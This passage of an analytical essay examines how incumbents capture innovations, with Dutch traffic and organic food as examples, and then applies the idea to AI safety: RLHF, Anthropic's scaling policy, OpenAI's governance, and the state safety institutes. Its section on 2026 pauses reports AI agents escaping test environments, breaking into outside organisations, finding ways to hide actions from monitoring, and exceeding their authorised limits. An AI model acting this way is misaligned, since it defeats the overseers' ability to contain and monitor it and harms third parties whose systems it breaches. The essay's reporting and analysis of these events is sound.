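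Any judgment about whether an innovation has been captured needs to specify the period it covers, because an innovation can change character more than once. In Pel's research, a plan to manage Dutch traffic as one network seemed incremental but had radical potential, while a plan to have all road users share the same space seemed radical and followed roughly the opposite course. Pel found that both alternated between quietly transforming the system and conforming to it. Someone who studied either plan for only a year or two could have reached the wrong conclusion.

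### Four questions

The evidence in a particular case can be organised under four questions:

1. What did the incumbent take?
2. What did it leave out?
3. Who pays for the innovation now?
4. Who can revoke it?

Capture requires the incumbent to take some part of the innovation. If it takes nothing, the case is suppression, false advertising or rejection. An observer should describe the part taken as exactly as possible, because its benefits are often real. Supermarkets, for example, took a method of farming that avoids most synthetic pesticides, which may satisfy a person who cares mainly about pesticides.

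An observer has to compare the reduced version with the earlier one to see what the incumbent left out. Losing the link between grower and household is serious for someone whose H3 is a network of local food economies.

Who pays matters for future translations as much as for past ones. An incumbent that provides the money can withhold it from the elements it dislikes without forbidding them. Members of a box scheme can choose to keep an unprofitable local grower in business, but a grower who sells almost everything to one supermarket has to grow what the supermarket's buyers will order next year. Incumbent money shows whose approval a project needs to continue, but it doesn't prove capture, since many good projects would have no money otherwise.

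The power to revoke an innovation matters most once the incumbent's original problem has passed. In 2006 the British government announced that all new homes in England would be zero-carbon from 2016, which would have made one of the eco-housing pioneers' aims compulsory, but it cancelled the plan in 2015. Organic food has somewhat firmer protection because only legislators can change what the label means, although a supermarket can stop stocking it at any time.

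## When being captured helps the innovator

Capture weakens an innovation but also spreads it. Supermarkets introduce organic vegetables to many people who would never have joined a box scheme, and some may later want things that a supermarket won't sell them. Pel argues that innovators can sometimes make use of this, so capture need not be a final defeat.

### The argument

Pel argues from three premises that capture can be a stage in an innovation's history and need not be the end. The first is that an innovation spreads only if potential adopters find it acceptable. The second is that it has to resemble the present system to some degree to be acceptable. The third is that people go on reinterpreting an innovation after they adopt it.

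The first premise is nearly true by definition when adoption is voluntary. A law can impose an innovation on people who dislike it, but legislators still have to find it acceptable. Pel also concedes that a disruptive innovation may break through when outside pressure or internal tension has weakened the present system.

The second premise leads to Pel's paradox of acceptable novelty, because an innovation has to be both radical and acceptable. Pel considers this a paradox only in its idealised form. In practice it is a trade-off that innovators can handle well or badly. An innovation may be familiar in some respects and new in others, or tame at first and radical later.

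The argument depends most on the third premise, that an innovation's meaning can keep changing after adoption. Otherwise, a tame version would stay tame. But the premise doesn't establish which direction the change will take. A supermarket can also keep reinterpreting organic food, and it has more money than the growers. The premises therefore support only the conclusion that capture *can* be a stage.

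### The Trojan horse

In the Greek legend, the besiegers of Troy left a wooden horse outside the city with soldiers hidden inside. The Trojans thought it would win them a goddess's favour, so they broke down part of their own wall to bring it in. Pel compares the horse to an innovation that looks harmless but could transform the system that adopts it. He stresses that the trick can fail, because the adopters may be just as clever as the innovators and may keep the horse and disarm the soldiers. He also mentions the Trojan Rabbit in *Monty Python and the Holy Grail*, whose builders forget to hide inside it. Some innovations are likewise welcome because they contain nothing that could transform the system.

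Pel's example of capture helping the innovator is Edison's imitation of gas lighting, which he takes from Andrew Hargadon and Yellowlees Douglas (2001), *When Innovations Meet Institutions*. Edison buried his wires much as gas companies buried their pipes, metered his customers' use, and made lamps about as bright as a gas jet. The familiar look was especially useful because faulty wiring killed several people in the early years. Hargadon and Douglas call his approach "robust design", in which the designer makes some features familiar, presents others as new and hides others, while leaving room for later uses. Edison's customers thought they were buying a better gas lamp, but the same kind of network could later power motors and radios.

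Edison's success is good evidence for the second premise, but it isn't a case of capture, because the gas companies didn't adopt his system in a reduced form. He competed with them, and his system's resemblance to theirs helped him win over their customers.

### One road network around The Hague

The Dutch traffic cases are closer to capture. Pel (2012) reconstructed them in *System Innovation as Synchronization* from documents, field observations and about a dozen interviews per case.

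The first began with traffic jams on the A4 motorway near The Hague. In October 2002 the transport minister appointed the Luteijn commission, a group of senior people from government and business named after its chairman, to design a "mobility market" combining new road capacity with charges for driving. But a new government dropped the charges at about the time the commission started.

In May 2003 the commission reported that the jams came from commuting across the whole region rather than from the motorway itself. Thirteen road authorities and three public transport operators each managed their own part of the region's network, and the commission wanted them to manage it together. They would start with easy measures, whose visible results would build enough trust for harder ones. The last step was to be a single transport authority, but the commission carefully avoided naming it, because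 such a body would have taken powers from the authorities whose help the commission needed.

A project team called SWINGH started work that June. Its manager told Pel about an exit from the A13 motorway where one of three lanes jammed every afternoon because of a red light at the end of the ramp. Everyone assumed the light belonged to the national road agency, but the agency had handed it to the town of Rijswijk some five years earlier, and The Hague had since annexed that part of Rijswijk. The Hague's traffic-light official learned in a meeting that the daily jam was his responsibility. He adjusted the light, and traffic on the motorway flowed again.

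Each group of adopters interpreted the idea differently. Traffic engineers saw a chance to plan roads on sound analysis. Local politicians and consultants cared less about the analysis than about the cooperation it made possible. Companies hoped for less red tape and found the meetings useful for lobbying. Few felt threatened, and in 2005 the national government asked other urban regions to base their transport policies on network analyses too.

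The same flexibility also made the plan less radical. Someone had to decide the network's boundaries and which of its problems came first, so an authority could use the language of networks to argue for what it already wanted for its own territory. Old conflicts returned once plans became detailed, and elections broke up the relationships that cooperation depended on. A provincial politician who had supported the approach concluded that the region needed new institutions, but the national government failed to pass the necessary legislation. When Pel finished his thesis in 2012, the region had not reached the last step.

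Pel admires the commission's tactics and considers them compatible with idealism, but he doesn't weigh their drawback for democracy. Voters and councillors can't object to a transport authority if its supporters have decided not to mention it. If they find out later, they may distrust the next proposal as well.

### Shared space

Shared space, whose best-known advocate was the Dutch traffic engineer Hans Monderman, sounded radical at first. It meant removing many of the signs, markings and separate lanes from a street so that drivers, cyclists and pedestrians would have to pay attention to one another. Hamilton-Baillie, in *Shared Space*, called it a "radically different approach" to street design and road safety. Supporters also used the slogan "safety through chaos", which attracted a lot of press coverage.

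The town of Haren was an early showcase. Citizens there helped design a new centre in which different kinds of traffic would mix. The local government liked the plan because the main road would no longer cut the centre in two. Many elderly residents felt threatened by it, and parents worried about their children. The cyclists' association had fought hard for the separate lanes that the plan would remove. The police objected that they would have no legal basis to enforce anything. Established traffic institutes wanted to restrict shared space to quiet residential areas until there was better evidence that it was safe.

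Designers made many compromises, so most of the streets they eventually built were less remarkable than the slogan. The promoters also felt that people had reduced shared space to a traffic technique, when it was meant to be a way for citizens and experts to design public places together. In a second booklet they put this process first and toned down their attack on road-safety doctrine. They also began a research project with an organisation for visually impaired people, whom they had at first overlooked even though people who can't see can't negotiate with drivers by eye contact.

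Pel interprets this as a change of tactics. Provocation made shared space famous, and its promoters then played down the part that alarmed people, in something like a Trojan horse strategy. But they may also have changed their minds for good reasons. A blind pedestrian who objects to a street without kerbs isn't an incumbent protecting the present system. If the objection leads to a safer street, the design has improved, even though it is less radical.

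Pel uses "capture" more broadly than it is used here. In another of his cases, the transport ministry lowered the speed limit to 80 km/h on a polluted stretch of motorway through Overschie, in Rotterdam. The environmental group Milieudefensie renamed such zones "health cordons" and took legal action to get more of them. The justice ministry's enforcement department liked the cameras that measured average speed and installed them on other roads. The transport ministry saw both as capture. Yet Milieudefensie was an outsider, and it wanted the zones to bring about more change than the ministry intended. Evidence that others took over an innovation therefore doesn't prove that incumbents tamed it.

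### Fitting in or changing the rules

Whether the captured version can still lead to wider change depends partly on how it succeeded. Adrian Smith and Rob Raven (2012), in *What is protective space?*, describe two ways for an innovation to leave the sheltered setting in which it developed. It can "fit and conform" by becoming competitive under the existing selection pressures, such as prices, regulations, infrastructure and people's habits. A solar panel does this when it is cheap enough to compete at the market price for electricity. Or its supporters can "stretch and transform" by changing those pressures until they favour the innovation, for example through a law that lets the panel's owner sell power to the neighbours.

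In these terms, the Luteijn commission planned to conform first and transform later. Nobody had to give up any powers to adjust a traffic light, whereas a regional authority would have changed who made the decisions. But conforming can make the later step harder. Once the light works, fewer people will see why they need a new authority. A grower who has specialised in three crops to win a supermarket contract may no longer be able to fill a varied vegetable box. On the other hand, an innovation that has conformed may have gained customers, money and a reputation, which its supporters can use to lobby for new rules.

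Renewable energy offers examples of both. *How to account for the dark sides of social innovation* (Pel, Wittmayer and colleagues, 2023) reviews research on households and groups that both produce and use renewable energy. Officials who value such groups for cutting emissions may reduce their wider aims, such as democratic control over energy, to numbers. Some of the new business models are close to ordinary profit-seeking. Many small projects may also distract from large reforms, and households without solar panels may have to pay for the grid on their own.

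Some of these problems have little to do with incumbents. In one survey of German energy communities, 60% of members had a university degree, and men aged 45 to 64 were strongly overrepresented. A cooperative like that could weaken the big power companies and still leave most of its neighbours out. Pel and colleagues warn against both "naive optimism" and "paralyzing critique" but don't say which outcomes count as bad. Their review also complicates the Trojan horse idea, since an innovation may escape capture and transform the system into something its first supporters didn't want.

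### Capture with open eyes

Tessa de Geus, a researcher in Rotterdam, accepts Pel's view that innovations move back and forth between being radical and being co-opted. Her dissertation, *Capturing change*, identifies four dynamics of capture in European energy projects: instrumentalisation, delegitimisation, (dis)empowerment and strategic capture. In the ordinary sense of the word, a government would be instrumentalising energy cooperatives if it supported them only to cut emissions. The term delegitimisation suggests that people stop seeing an innovation as rightful or credible, and (dis)empowerment that participants gain or lose power. Strategic capture is the closest of the four to the Trojan horse, if it means that innovators accept capture on purpose.

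De Geus also worked with six cities, including Dublin and Valencia, on plans to become climate-neutral by 2050. They used transition management, an approach to governing that relies on long-term goals, experiments and frequent revision. In the Erasmus University Rotterdam interview *Keeping your radical core in transition management is a balancing act*, she says it is fine for incumbents to capture this approach, and even necessary if it is to have an impact, as long as the people involved keep their "eyes open" and organise criticism of their own work.

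One of her examples shows why innovators who notice that they are being captured may also need some way to act on it, such as an outside body that can demand evidence. In Brest, organisations from several sectors wrote their own performance agreements, then monitored and reported on their own progress. Outsiders could not easily tell whether the organisations were keeping their promises, or do anything about it if they weren't. In *Biting the bullet*, a related work on the democratic legitimacy of transition management, de Geus and Wittmayer recommend that cities use their framework when designing accountability structures.

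### Can the argument be refuted?

Pel's modest conclusion, that capture can be a stage on the way to transformation, is almost impossible to refute. He calls both transformation and domestication "passing moments", and he sets no date by which a captured innovation must have changed anything. One captured innovation that went on to transform the system would be enough to prove this, but no number of failures could disprove it, because any of them might still succeed later.

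However, none of Pel's cases clearly shows a captured innovation going on to transform a system. Edison transformed lighting without being captured. The network plan and shared space both alternated between radical and tame forms, which supports the third premise, but neither had transformed Dutch traffic by 2012. Pel acknowledges that he is generalising from a few cases.

In 2015 the municipalities around Rotterdam and The Hague set up a joint regional body with its own transport authority. A supporter of Pel could argue that the Luteijn commission had finally changed the system from within. But national legislation had just abolished the two older city regions that ran public transport there, so the municipalities might have created the new body even without the commission. To credit the commission, we would need evidence that its years of cooperation made the authority more likely or more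 powerful.

The argument becomes testable as advice. Let *a* be the chance that incumbents adopt a tame version of an innovation, *r* the chance that the adopted version later regains what it lost, and *u* the chance that an uncompromising version succeeds without them. If innovators have to choose one course, and timing and side effects are ignored, they should accept capture when

*a* × *r* > *u*.

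Suppose, for illustration, that *a* is 80% and *u* is 5%. If *r* is 10%, accepting capture gives an 8% chance of success and is the better choice. If *r* is only 5%, the chance falls to 4% and refusing is better. The advice therefore depends on how large *r* is, which is the point in dispute. Pel's premises give reasons to think that *a* is much larger than *u* and that *r* is above zero, but they don't show how large *r* is. Researchers could estimate it by following many captured innovations for a fixed number of years and counting how many regained the missing part.

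### Permanent capture

A test of this kind also needs a definition of failure. *Transformative Social Innovation and (Dis)Empowerment* (Avelino, Wittmayer and colleagues, 2017) defines transformative change as an irreversible, persistent adjustment in a society's values, outlooks and behaviour. By analogy, permanent capture would be an irreversible loss of an innovation's power to bring about such change. Nobody can observe such a loss directly, because someone may always revive an old idea.

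A more practical standard is to call capture permanent when the adopted version has lost the part that threatened incumbents, no group has both the will and the means to restore it, and a good opportunity has passed without the part being restored. That opportunity could be a crisis, a change of government or the end of a long contract. Until one arises, the lack of a recovery is only weak evidence that capture is permanent, since even a healthy movement may have to wait.

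Anyone who claims that a captured innovation will still transform the system should therefore say which missing part will return, who will bring it back, and by when. Organic food doesn't count as permanently captured as long as box schemes survive and their growers want to expand. The network plan didn't count as permanently captured in 2012 either, because officials in the region were still calling for stronger joint control. An energy cooperative would count if its members had sold their panels to a power company and disbanded, and nobody tried to start again when a new law gave small producers better terms.

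## Safety ideas inside AI companies

Organic farming reached supermarkets from outside, but the people who proposed AI safety ideas have often worked at or founded the companies that later adopted them. This makes the four questions about capture harder to answer, because the innovators may themselves be the incumbents a few years later. Three ideas have changed enough to compare an early version with a later one: training models on human feedback, promising to pause development, and placing OpenAI under a nonprofit.

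### Training on human feedback

Reinforcement learning trains an AI system by giving it a numerical reward when it behaves well. In a video game the score can serve as the reward, but nobody can write a rule that scores every helpful answer. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) proposed learning the reward from people's choices instead. A person looks at two short clips of the system's behaviour and picks the better one. A second AI model, called the reward model, learns to predict these choices, and the first system then trains to get high scores from it.

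The reward model gives each clip a score. If the scores are *x* and *y*, the predicted chance that a person will prefer the first clip is

e^*x* / (e^*x* + e^*y*).

Scores of 2 and 1, for example, give a 73% chance that a person will choose the higher-scoring clip. When people choose differently from the prediction, training adjusts the scores to fit. The reward model can then judge clips that nobody has watched, so Christiano and colleagues needed human feedback on less than 1% of the system's interactions with its environment, and could train a complex new behaviour with about an hour of a person's time. They wanted people to be able to give AI systems goals too complicated to write down, and human oversight to require little enough labour to be practical for the most advanced systems.

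Five years later the method helped turn language models into products. GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, had learned only to continue a text, so it might answer a question with more questions. Long Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI first trained it on answers that people had written. They then had people rank the model's answers, and used a reward model based on those rankings to train it further. In their 2022 results, raters preferred a retrained model with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) to the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. When both models had 175 billion, raters preferred the retrained one about 85% of the time. OpenAI used much the same method for ChatGPT, which it launched that November.

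### Did safety research speed up the race?

Some people who worry about AI regard this as a disaster. They argue that human feedback made language models profitable, which brought in money and left less time to solve harder safety problems. One critic guessed that ChatGPT had the effect of about $10 billion of extra investment in AI capabilities, because it set off a race between Google and Microsoft and raised OpenAI's valuation. He attributed most of this effect to human feedback because he saw it as nearly the only difference between GPT-3 and ChatGPT. That overstates the role of human feedback, since ChatGPT also ran on a newer underlying model.

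Paul Christiano, first author of the 2017 paper, defended the research in 2023. He argued that the simplest plausible way to make an AI system do what people want is to have people evaluate its actions and train it accordingly, so researchers needed to get this basic version working before they could study where it fails. He also thought that human feedback contributed little to revenue at the time, because training a model to imitate good examples worked nearly as well and cruder fixes could deal with many obvious faults. And he doubted that the companies would have gone without the method, since he thought the team behind ChatGPT would have arrived at it, or something equally good, without his work.

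The 85% result doesn't refute Christiano's claim about revenue, because it compares the final model with a GPT-3 that had received neither written examples nor feedback. His claim that others would have developed the method anyway is also plausible, but if so, the 2017 research's prolonging and opening effects were both small, except for whatever safety researchers learned by having the method early. Christiano found one objection on this point compelling, that most of the follow-up techniques did not work well on GPT-3. This makes the early start less valuable if further progress had to wait for better models.

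This research gave companies a practical way to make models behave as raters prefer. Companies still lack a full answer to its hardest problem, which is that raters who can't tell a correct answer from a convincing one will reward both. This gap isn't evidence of capture, because nobody had a working solution that companies could have left out. Companies pay for the training and can replace it with another method whenever they like.

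The early version also never threatened anyone's control, because it offered a way to steer a model without settling who should steer it. It therefore does almost nothing directly to open the way for someone who wants AI under binding public control, and its commercial success may have prolonged the present race. For someone who wants company-led AI with strong safety practices, it has both effects, like the leased batteries in the earlier example. It gives a company that intends to behave responsibly a means of shaping its models, which such a company needs, but it also helps pay for the next, more capable model.

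### When capability passes for safety

Customers may prefer a retrained model because it is safer or because it is better at its job. *Safetywashing* (2024), by Richard Ren and colleagues, examined the same problem in the tests researchers use to measure safety. They gave each of dozens of models a single capability score based on standard tests of knowledge and reasoning, then calculated how closely scores on each safety test correlated with it. Scores on many safety tests rose with general capability and with the amount of computing used in training. Ren and colleagues warned that a company could therefore present an ordinary improvement in capability as progress on safety, which they called "safetywashing". They proposed that safety research pursue goals that can be separated empirically from general capability.

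A safety test can still be useful when its scores correlate strongly with capability. A model that knows more may give fewer false medical answers, which helps patients. But that improvement would probably have happened without any safety work, so a safety team deserves little credit for it. A good safety technique might also improve capability as a side effect, and someone who judged it strictly by the correlations would wrongly dismiss it.

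Two years later, companies were still looking for measures that separate capability from safety. In an essay of 30 November 2026, reported in The Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4* (2026), OpenAI proposed thresholds based largely on perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, which it treats as the closest equivalent to a model's IQ. To pass the first threshold, a company would have to show that people could still monitor its models. This resembles the separation that Ren and colleagues asked for, since a rise in capability would be a reason for more safeguards and could not also be used as evidence of safety. OpenAI intends to publish its own perplexity figures, but figures that a company calculates for itself are still open to the original suspicion.

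### A promise to pause

Other safety researchers wanted companies to commit to safety rules in advance. Anthropic (2023) published its Responsible Scaling Policy that September and acknowledged that the policy followed a framework under development by Christiano and ARC Evals, a testing group now called METR. The policy sorted models into AI Safety Levels, loosely based on the rules for laboratories that handle dangerous germs. Level 2 covered the models of the time. Level 3 covered any model that would substantially raise the risk of catastrophic misuse, or that showed early signs of being able to copy itself and survive without human help. Each level required its own safeguards, and Anthropic promised to "pause the scaling" of its models, or delay their release, whenever it could not put those safeguards in place.

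Anthropic's *Responsible Capability Scaling*, a statement for the British government, called this promise "perhaps the most notable aspect" of the policy. A footnote in the policy's first version added that Anthropic would not assign a dangerous model to a lower level just because its competitors had dangerous models too.

Anthropic loosened some details over the next two years but kept the promise. The October 2024 revision replaced several fixed testing rules with general ones and allowed six months between full evaluations instead of three. Anthropic said the shorter interval had led to hurried testing, and it admitted some small breaches, including a round of tests that finished three days late. In March 2025 it dropped its commitment to define the tests for each level before building models at the level below. In May it excluded sophisticated insiders from the attackers that level 3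 security had to stop, because it thought the few employees able to steal a model added little to the risk. It put the level 3 safeguards into use that month. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) still described a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards.

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped the earlier promise to pause. The policy separates what Anthropic will do regardless of its rivals from what it recommends for the whole industry, and Anthropic writes that it "cannot commit to following" the recommendations on its own. It still promises to delay a highly capable model if it has clear evidence of a significant lead, or if it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model has contained the risk and its own safeguards are worse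 than theirs. Anthropic no longer promises to pause in a close race against at least one careless competitor, where pausing would put it at the greatest disadvantage.

Anthropic (2026) gave several reasons for the change. It had expected the thresholds to produce agreement about danger, but the test results were ambiguous. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could not show that the risk was low, but passing them didn't show that the risk was high. Slower laboratory trials did not settle the question, and more powerful models were available by the time the trials ended. Governments had also acted slowly, and some of the safeguards for the higher levels might be impossible for one company to achieve alone. Anthropic cited a RAND report, according to which stopping the most capable state attackers was "currently not possible" and would probably need help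 from national security agencies.

The main argument was about competition. When a careful company pauses its own models, the world becomes safer only if the pause reduces the risk from those models by more than it increases the risk from less careful companies taking the lead. Anthropic's reasoning is that the increase could be larger, because the companies with the weakest protections would set the pace while the careful ones lost their ability to do safety research. According to Semafor, an executive told *TIME* that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". The logic is sound, but the increase in risk is very hard to estimate, and the company making the estimate earns more if the estimate is high. Anthropic also conceded that the situation it feared had not yet arisen.

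thezvi writes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders who follow Anthropic closely believed it had broken its commitments, and some concluded that no AI company's safety promises were worth anything. In Anthropic's favour, it announced the change openly. It considered keeping the promise on paper while defining the higher levels so weakly that it would never have to pause, but rejected this as contrary to the spirit of the policy.

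Anthropic also added a duty to publish a Risk Report every three to six months and a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a list of goals against which it grades its own progress. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that the company met one goal almost three months early. The goal was to build an internal method for finding ways around its biological weapons filters that would do at least as well as all the outsiders in its reward programme combined. A company can do all of this useful work without ever halting a model.

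### Captured, or merely honest?

Anthropic kept the thresholds, testing and public reporting from its 2023 policy but dropped the duty to stop regardless of what its rivals do. The company funds the policy, and its board can change it after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body within Anthropic's governance meant to protect its public mission. Outsiders can read the record of changes but cannot block them.

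The removal of the duty to stop fits both capture and modest reform. The duty was the part that most threatened the company's position, but it was also by far the most expensive, and a modest reformer drops expensive parts too. Anthropic's actions when it had a reason to stop are better evidence of which it was.

The policy may also have changed other companies. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months, and several governments later made such documents compulsory. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, calls this mechanism a "Race to the Top". In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) says he asks new employees to tell the companies they turned down which responsible practice attracted them to Anthropic. Once a few have done so, he writes, those companies almost always take more interest in the practice.

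Timing alone doesn't show that Anthropic caused the other frameworks, since the British government was asking all the leading companies for such policies in 2023. Companies that follow Anthropic when it strengthens its safety policies also have a precedent for following it if it weakens them. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, a response to Amodei's essay, thezvi adds that a company that tries to lead the industry in order to improve it also pushes its rivals to build faster. Amodei accepts this tension. He also says that the Race to the Top still works, though less powerfully, for a company that isn't in the lead, which weakens the case for leading.

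### The pauses of 2026

Within six months of Anthropic dropping its promise, both it and OpenAI had paused some of their training. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents, AI systems that carry out long tasks on their own, escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. In August, OpenAI announced that it had halted reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, and that its largest planned training run would stay on hold for longer.

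*OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) presents the escape as the cause of the slowdown. *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (Help Net Security, 2026) gives a second cause, early evidence that OpenAI's next model, Astra, might reach the "Critical" level for cyberattacks in the company's safety policy, the Preparedness Framework. The policy therefore had some influence, and it clearly affected the monitoring. After OpenAI decided on 7 August that Astra might have critical capabilities, it extended a new rule to every use of Astra that involved tools. The rule says that staff should stop the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that a serious alert is false. The monitoring adds about 20% to the computing cost of whatever it covers. Because the evidence on Astra arrived within weeks of the break-in, however, nobody outside OpenAI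 can tell whether the framework alone would have stopped any training.

Anthropic's pause came after its models had broken into outside organisations during tests. Fortune (2026) reports that the company had moved about 150 product engineers to security work since April and cut off most outgoing internet traffic from its computing clusters by default. Safety experts told Fortune they welcomed the new controls and pauses, though some wanted more.

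In September, OpenAI stopped training its most capable models after a research model used a configuration error to gain limited access to the internet. According to the Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, the company then set teams of agents to break out of its research environments, and they found unknown software flaws that let them escape, move between systems and reach the live internet. OpenAI fixed the flaws and resumed training on 1 October. Three weeks later, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), METR and Redwood Research disclosed other weaknesses from a pilot review earlier in the year, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it had patched every flaw affecting its production safeguards, but the two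 groups had not verified the fixes.

In late September the *Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI had also shelved a model, GPT-6.1 Astra, which was due for release in October, after it failed to stay reliably within its authorised limits in internal tests. Acting on test results before the public has the model is much closer to what the safety frameworks promised in 2023.

Anthropic went further in November, although there had been no new incident. It postponed the first stage of training its next model from November to January and paused the general release of new advanced models. Landymore (2026), in *Sam Altman Says He’s Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*, quotes Amodei as saying the company needed time to improve "the security guarding its model weights and the quality of its alignment". Weights are a model's parameters, so anyone who steals them has the model. Anthropic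 will also wait 14 days before it uses a newly trained model to help develop later ones. Amodei called the delays costly, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) notes that smaller research projects continue during the delay and will recover some of the lost time, although Amodei said he would extend it if security had not improved enough by January.

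In April, Anthropic added a sentence to its Responsible Scaling Policy to make clear that it remained free to pause even when the policy did not require it. It used that freedom in the November delay, and nobody has cited a clause of the policy that required the delay.

This counts against the harshest reading of version 3.0, that Anthropic gave up its promise because it never meant to stop. It also shows what a promise would add, because under the 2023 policy training was supposed to resume when the company had met a published standard, whereas the pauses of 2026 ended, or will end, when management is satisfied. Financial pressure may now make management easier to satisfy. Anthropic sold shares to the public on 19 November, eleven days before announcing its delay, and reached a value of $2 trillion on its first day of trading before falling to about $1.3 trillion. OpenAI says that its September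 pause put it at a real competitive disadvantage and that it did not know whether other companies followed comparable standards. *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (Axios, 2026) describes a July letter in which employees of several companies similarly wrote that no company could risk slowing down alone.

A supporter of the company-led future has reason to be disappointed that Anthropic removed the duty to stop from its policy, but also reason to be hopeful, because both companies began to practise a version of it soon afterwards, at some cost. For a supporter of public control, the pauses in themselves do little to open the way to that future, because the companies decided when to start and stop. They would hinder it if legislators took them as proof that the industry can restrain itself. Amodei has argued against that conclusion because he thinks only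 a law can make every company comply.

### A nonprofit in charge

OpenAI's founders set it up as a nonprofit in December 2015 so that it could work for the benefit of humanity without having to earn a return for investors. By 2019 they had concluded that they would need billions of dollars for computers and staff, more than they could expect from donations. They created a company controlled by the nonprofit and capped investors' profits. The cap for the first investors was 100 times their original stake. Any profits above investors' caps would go to the nonprofit.

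In November 2023, OpenAI's nonprofit board dismissed Sam Altman, the chief executive, saying that he had not been consistently candid with it. Almost all the staff threatened to leave, and Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, offered to hire them. Altman returned within five days, and most of the directors who had removed him left the board. They had the legal right to dismiss him, but they could not use it without losing the organisation they were supposed to control.

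In December 2024 OpenAI proposed turning the company into a public benefit corporation, whose directors must balance profit against a stated public purpose. The nonprofit would have held shares but given up control. OpenAI said that it again needed more capital than it had imagined, and that investors putting in such sums wanted ordinary shares. SoftBank then led a $40 billion funding round that could shrink to $20 billion if OpenAI did not restructure by the end of 2025.

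OpenAI gave up part of the plan in May 2025 and said that the nonprofit would stay in control. It credited conversations with civic leaders and with the attorneys general of Delaware and California, who supervise charities in those states. The Czech news report *Jazykový model ChatGPT postihly výpadky, část potíží přetrvává*, from Aktuálně.cz, attributed the change to public opposition. Both explanations can be true, because public opposition makes it easier for an elected official to refuse such a plan.

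OpenAI's October 2025 restructuring removed the cap on profits. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received about 26% of the company, slightly less than Microsoft. It appoints the company's directors and can remove them. State attorneys general obtained further conditions. On questions of safety and security, the directors must consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests. The foundation's safety committee can require the company to halt a release, and the company must notify the attorneys general of major changes.

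The investors and managers thus kept nonprofit control but dropped the cap on what investors can earn. The financial changes make a strong case for capture. The cap cost investors more than any other element, and it was meant to give the public any enormous profits from AI. In place of the cap, the foundation has a very valuable stake in the company it oversees, but its wealth now depends on that company's share price. When the restructuring closed, most of the foundation's directors also sat on the company's board.

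OpenAI has less control over the commitments it made to two attorneys general than Anthropic has over its Responsible Scaling Policy, which Anthropic's board can rewrite. OpenAI can't simply withdraw from its commitments, because the attorneys general could take it to court. Binding public control would need much more than this, but the arrangement is a small step towards it because public officials used existing charity law to extract conditions from a frontier AI company.

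The company-led future depends more on whether the safety committee would use its power. The committee could show this by halting a release that management wanted. The pauses of 2026 don't show this, because OpenAI has described them as the company's own decisions. After the events of 2023, the committee would also need enough staff to accept the halt.

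## Government and third-party oversight of AI

Charity law gave state attorneys general authority over OpenAI, but not over Anthropic or Google, which were never charities. Since 2023 governments have looked for other ways to oversee frontier AI companies. They have set up public institutes to test models, turned the companies' own safety frameworks into legal duties, and begun to organise outside audits. In 2026 some people inside the companies also called for a coordinated slowdown.

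Legislators often base AI oversight rules on practices that incumbent companies already follow. The risk is that the law will never require more than those practices.

### The British and American institutes

Britain and the United States each founded an AI Safety Institute in November 2023 and renamed it in 2025. The British body became the AI Security Institute in February, and the American one became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June. Each body's mandate is better evidence of its priorities than its name, though some observers saw dropping the word "safety" as a retreat.

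The UK Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023) sets out three jobs for the institute: evaluating advanced AI systems, doing safety research and sharing information. The evaluations were to cover misuse, such as help with weapons or cyberattacks; harm to society, including bias and discrimination; the strength of safeguards; and loss of human control. The institute was "not a regulator", would take no responsibility for decisions to release a model, and would not certify any system as safe.

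Fifteen months later, technology secretary Peter Kyle (2025) told Parliament in his statement *AI Security Institute* that the new name better reflected the priorities the team had always had. He said the team focused on serious risks with security implications, such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse, and that its work did not centre on bias or freedom of speech. However, the 2023 document had listed biased outputs and systemic discrimination among the things to evaluate, so the government had narrowed the mandate. It kept loss of control within the mandate, since Kyle warned that risks might come "from the models themselves".

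Companies might be glad to see tests for bias go, since these can embarrass them about products already on sale. But Kyle assigned the subject to other parts of his department, and his statement gives no sign that companies asked for the change. The AI Now Institute's *AI Now Statement on the UK AI Safety Institute Transition* objects instead to a turn towards using frontier AI in defence. The UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, the press release about the new name, describes the defence partnership as a way to assess risks. It also announces an agreement to explore using Anthropic's models in public services. A government that hopes to use a company's models has an extra reason to stay on good terms with the company while testing them.

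The institute's work since then suggests that it hasn't been tamed. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) credits it with finding dozens of vulnerabilities in models before release, and reports that several other national institutes use its testing software, Inspect. The institute's evaluators also measure how long a cyber task AI systems can complete on their own. They had estimated that this length was doubling every eight months, according to ITPro's *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns*, but by February 2026 they put the doubling time at under five months.

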